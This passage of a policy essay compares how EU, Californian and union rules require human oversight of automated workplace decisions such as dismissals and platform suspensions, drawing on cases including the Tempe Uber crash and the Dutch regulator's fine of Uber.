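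The way an employer complies with an oversight requirement can reveal more than whether it complies. Suppose the retailer's software scores its refund operators and recommends which ones to dismiss, and a new law requires a person to confirm each dismissal. The retailer could choose a reviewer who may overturn recommendations or, for about the same hourly wage, one who may only sign them. If it chooses the second, wages don't explain the choice, but fear of lawsuits might, because reviewers with more discretion could treat similar cases differently.

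### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include hiring, promoting and dismissing people and monitoring their performance. Refunds are not on the list, so the retailer's refund agent would normally escape these duties, but software that ranks the operators would not. In *Regulating AI at Work*, a set of policy proposals, Adams-Prassl expects algorithmic management to count as high-risk in most cases, although some of the software may fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

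Article 14 applies to the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
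- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to enable human oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't generally require anyone to approve individual decisions, so central monitoring could satisfy it as well as an operator-in-the-loop design. However, for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

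Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, has the same wording. Article 26 doesn't mention time. A regulator could treat time as part of "support", but the article also protects the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities". A deployer might therefore meet the requirement on paper even if a reviewer with the authority to reject a dismissal has only 15 seconds to consider it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

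Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but they don't need the workers' or representatives' consent. Employers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. As with truckers' electronic logs, these records could make it cheaper for employers to monitor the people who check the system.

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The same amendments softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

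If a high-risk system is already in use when the rules take effect, they will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Employers therefore have a reason to buy systems early. Researchers can compare older systems with newer ones, but the comparison is weak because the employers most eager to avoid oversight may be the ones that buy just before the deadline.

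### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has stricter rules for companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which use software to assign jobs, set pay and suspend workers. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. This applies to self-employed workers as well as employees.

Platforms must also have "sufficient human resources" to oversee their automated decisions, which comes closer to requiring that overseers have enough time than anything in Article 26 of the AI Act. The overseers must have the authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. That protection could matter a great deal if, for example, managers expect reviewers to confirm 95% of suspensions, because a reviewer who confirms 70% will look slow or soft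 even if the extra reversals are correct.

Workers are entitled to know the main factors behind automated decisions and how much weight each one has. They can demand an explanation from a contact person, and the platform must give them written reasons if it suspends them or refuses to pay. Every two years, platforms must evaluate how their systems' decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives involved. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the software or switching it off.

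However, a directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and most governments haven't passed them. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that all but four member states missed the December 2, 2026 deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, found the day before that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws, while eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Until a country passes these laws, its couriers generally can't sue a platform for breaking the directive.

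The rule on suspensions may also miss less visible decisions. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) discusses freelancers who stay on a platform for months while client invitations gradually stop. A lower search ranking can reduce someone's work as much as a suspension, but there may be no single decision for a human to make or the worker to challenge.

### California's definition of a human decision

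California completed privacy regulations on automated decisions in September 2025. From January 1, 2027, larger businesses will have to follow them for decisions about hiring, pay, work assignments, promotion and dismissal. If software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, the employer has to notify people in advance, explain decisions on request and, in some cases, let people opt out. An employer can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

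These duties don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer can either comply with the rules on automation or pay for a reviewer who meets these requirements. If notices and appeals cost more than the reviewer, even an employer with no interest in human judgement will hire the reviewer. The requirements don't set a minimum time for reviewing each case.

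California's legislature tried to go further in 2025 by passing SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relied mainly on software, a reviewer would have had to gather other evidence, such as personnel files or witness accounts. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, as he had earlier bills to keep human operators in heavy driverless trucks.

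| Rule | Time | Information | Authority | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from December 2027 for employment | Not mentioned, unless "support" includes it | Training, and a system whose output the overseer can interpret | To override or stop the system | National regulators |
| Platform Work Directive | Enough staff for effective oversight | Training, and regular evaluations of the system's effects | To override decisions, with protection from dismissal | National authorities and courts, once national law is in place |
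| California's regulations, from January 2027 | Not mentioned | The output and other relevant information | To make or change the decision | The state's privacy agency and attorney general |

All three rules require authority, which costs an employer little to grant in a job description. They are vaguer about time, which costs wages.

### Three kinds of legal overseer

Employers may find some of these rules useful. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), asks why lawmakers keep requiring human oversight when studies consistently find that it doesn't improve performance. Goldenfein's answer is that the requirement also works as a tool for managers, who can use it to coordinate legal compliance, efficiency and liability. How they do so depends on which of three roles the law gives the overseer. The examples here are illustrations, not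 Goldenfein's own:

- *Final decision-maker.* The software recommends and a person decides, as when a platform's employee confirms a suspension. The software can do nearly all the work, while the decision legally belongs to the person who confirmed it.
- *System operator.* A person runs or watches the system and can intervene, as Article 14 of the AI Act envisages. The employer can decide how many systems each person watches, and so how much the oversight costs.
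- *Supply-chain input.* An organisation obtains human oversight from elsewhere, as it might obtain software or data. A vendor could sell the retailer a refund agent together with reviewers who work for a contractor abroad. The retailer could then show that a person had checked each disputed refund without employing that person.

These rules are a weaker test of power than they first appear, because employers may want some of them. A manager who wants to automate dismissals may welcome a law that requires a signature, which makes the process look lawful and costs very little. Driverless-vehicle companies, by contrast, fought bills that would have required a paid operator in every heavy truck. Employers are therefore likely to accept oversight rules more readily when the required person costs little and rarely interferes.

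Goldenfein's case studies can show that some organisations use oversight rules in this way, but not how many do. Liability is also a business cost, so a retailer that adds a reviewer to avoid a lawsuit could be acting for profit alone, even if the reviewer ends up taking the blame for the retailer's software.

### Blame without control

Passi and Singh use the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas this person protects the technology and the company behind it.

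In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The driver was at fault, but Uber had chosen an oversight design that depended on one person's constant attention.

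A law that requires a human overseer can put more people in this position. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human because an algorithm is bad at something. The combination may have the weaknesses of both, for example if the software misses unusual cases and the person is too rushed to notice them.

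In *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, Kak and Green (2021) challenged governments' growing reliance on policies for human oversight of government algorithms. In a longer 2022 study of 41 such policies, Ben Green argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies give governments an excuse to adopt flawed algorithms, since officials can point to the human who is supposed to catch the errors.

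Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works before adopting it. The public could then review and reject the proposal. A retailer following the same approach would test its reviewers on known mistakes before automating dismissals.

The experiments on approval prompts support Green's first criticism when checks are rapid and repetitive. They are weaker evidence about a person who spends an hour reviewing one dismissal and talks to the worker concerned. Green's remedy also relies on a public body that answers to voters. A private employer has no electorate, and the closest equivalent may be a union or works council with the right to refuse a system.

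### Accountability and a route of appeal

A human decision-maker can be worth having even without catching more errors. Someone has to explain a dismissal, listen to the worker's reply and answer for the result, and software can't take responsibility in this way. *Freedom under algorithms* (2025) argues that human decision-makers also matter for personal freedom, because people can make plans only if they can roughly foresee the results of their choices. Workers learn to predict a human manager through ordinary social contact, but they can't do this with software, whose decisions platform workers often find random and hard to contest.

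Human managers can be hard to predict too, as Amazon's warehouse workers found. The case for an appeal still holds, because a worker with a false record needs someone with the authority to correct it.

Appeals may also use human attention better than routine approval does. Suppose software proposes 1,000 suspensions, 100 of them mistaken. If reviewers catch 13.6% of the mistakes, the same share as the testers in Anthropic's trial, requiring their approval for every suspension would prevent about 14 of the mistaken ones. If instead the suspensions take effect at once, and 60 of the wrongly suspended workers appeal along with 90 others, reviewers have only 150 cases and can spend more than six times as long on each. Two in five of those cases are mistakes, and the workers can supply evidence that the software never had. These figures are invented, apart from the 13.6%, but the advantage should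 hold wherever the people harmed know about the mistake and can complain without undue hardship.

Some evidence suggests that such mistakes are common. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch cite its survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. But workers can lose income while waiting for an answer, and the 40 people in the example who didn't appeal would get nothing. Requiring a human to decide first could protect them, provided the human really considered each case.

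### Works councils and monitoring technology

German works councils have a legal right that resembles what Green proposes. Under section 87(1), number 6, of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair makes a binding decision. A council can also ask a labour court to stop an employer that goes ahead without its agreement.

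This right covers some systems that the AI Act's high-risk rules do not. If the refund agent's log showed which operator approved each refund and how long it took, a German retailer with a works council would need the council's agreement to use the agent at all. The council could insist that managers never use the log to discipline anyone. It has no equivalent right to require that operators keep the power to reject a refund, although it could ask for that as part of a deal.

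A 2024 case in Hamburg showed the limits of the right. An employer had let staff use ChatGPT through a web browser with their own accounts, and the works council asked the labour court to stop this. The court refused, partly because the employer couldn't see the data in those accounts and so couldn't use the tool for monitoring. Works councils also exist only where employees have elected them.

Some evidence suggests that such rights change what happens at work. In case studies of service work in the German and Norwegian telecommunications industries, published in 2023, Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady found that worker representatives had used their bargaining rights and data-protection law to negotiate limits on algorithmic management, including on how managers could use data about individuals. The European survey of digital monitoring did not record these details. The industry's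 unions are unusually strong in both countries, so the cases show what representatives can achieve in favourable conditions rather than what they usually achieve.

Employers sometimes give workers a say without such a law. Adams-Prassl describes how the British telecommunications company BT developed software to assign jobs to its repair engineers, with advice from the engineers. The company got the savings it wanted, and the engineers kept some influence over their schedules. This fits the efficiency explanation, because the engineers knew things about the work that the designers needed to know. But an employer that grants influence voluntarily can also withdraw it, as General Electric did at Lynn.

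### Dockworkers, writers and nurses

American unions have to win such rights through bargaining. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024, with automation one of the main issues. The six-year contract its members ratified in February 2025 continues a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment. The previous contract defined "fully automated" equipment as machinery "devoid of human interaction". Employers can introduce partly automated equipment only after agreeing with the union on staffing and job protections, and disputes can go to arbitration.

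The ban guarantees that a person is involved, but that person may have little to decide. At some terminals in Virginia, cranes stack containers by themselves, and an operator in a control room takes over for the last few feet when a crane loads a container onto a truck. A union leader complained during the negotiations that such cranes did about 95% of their work without a person. The clause mainly protects jobs, and it has some force. In June 2024 the union broke off contract talks because a terminal operator was using an automatic gate to process trucks without union labour at several ports, including Mobile, Alabama.

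It is unclear whether the dockworkers have blocked a more productive design, because the record of port automation is mixed. McKinsey reported in 2018 that automated ports had typically cut operating costs by 15–35%, while their productivity had fallen by 7–15%. A port operator could therefore gain from replacing dockworkers even if containers moved more slowly. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model predicts this kind of automation where workers earn more than the market rate.

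Film and television writers won protections against studios' use of AI after a 148-day strike in 2023. The Writers Guild of America's new contract barred studios from requiring writers to use AI software such as ChatGPT, and required studios to tell writers if any material they gave them came from AI. Text produced by AI didn't count as "literary material", so a studio that generated a draft and hired a writer to improve it couldn't treat the draft as an earlier writer's work to reduce the new writer's pay or credit.

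The rule on pay may be more effective than an approval requirement, because it removes much of what a studio would save by starting with an AI draft, and no one has to judge whether the writer's involvement was meaningful. The disclosure rule is harder to enforce. The guild can take a breach to arbitration, but a writer would first have to find out that software had produced an executive's outline.

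In January 2026, almost 15,000 nurses at three private hospital systems in New York City went on strike, mainly over staffing, health benefits and safety, but also over the use of AI. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association, said the contracts that ended the strike in February included safeguards on AI. "Safeguards" could mean anything from advance notice of new software to a right to overrule it, and only a right to overrule it would give nurses the final decision.

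The difference matters to nurses because their professional licence makes them answerable for their patients. Suppose software rates a patient as low-risk and recommends a check every four hours, but the nurse thinks the patient looks worse. A nurse who needs a supervisor's permission to check more often can end up in a moral crumple zone, blamed for harm they had little power to prevent. A useful clause would let nurses act on their own judgement without punishment and provide enough staff to make that possible. The contracts are less than a year old, so arbitrators have had little time to interpret them and researchers have had little time to study whether care has changed.

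### Whether the required person decides

A dispute over Uber shows how hard it is to establish that a person made a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have major consequences for people. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for decisions Uber made between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers. In the Dutch regulator's view, Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. A summary by the French regulator CNIL, *Automated decisions*, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

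Uber disagrees. According to the Reuters report carried by Euronext, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling quotes Uber as saying that its policies include human reviews, and reports that the company will appeal. A policy of human review can't settle the disagreement, which is about what Uber's staff did in each case.

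Courts have sometimes examined how much people actually contributed to a decision, not just who formally made it. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their part was little more than symbolic and noted that Uber had not shown what qualifications they had. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a German case that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides whether to grant the loan.

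To tell whether reviewers really decide, an inspector would need to see how long they spend on each case, what information they open, how often they reverse the software, and what happens to those who reverse it often. The reversal rate means little by itself, because reviewers who confirm 99% of dismissals may have excellent software or may not be reading the cases. Planted errors, such as a score calculated from another operator's shifts, would help distinguish the two. If reviewers confirm those dismissals as readily as the others, the software is making the decisions they sign.
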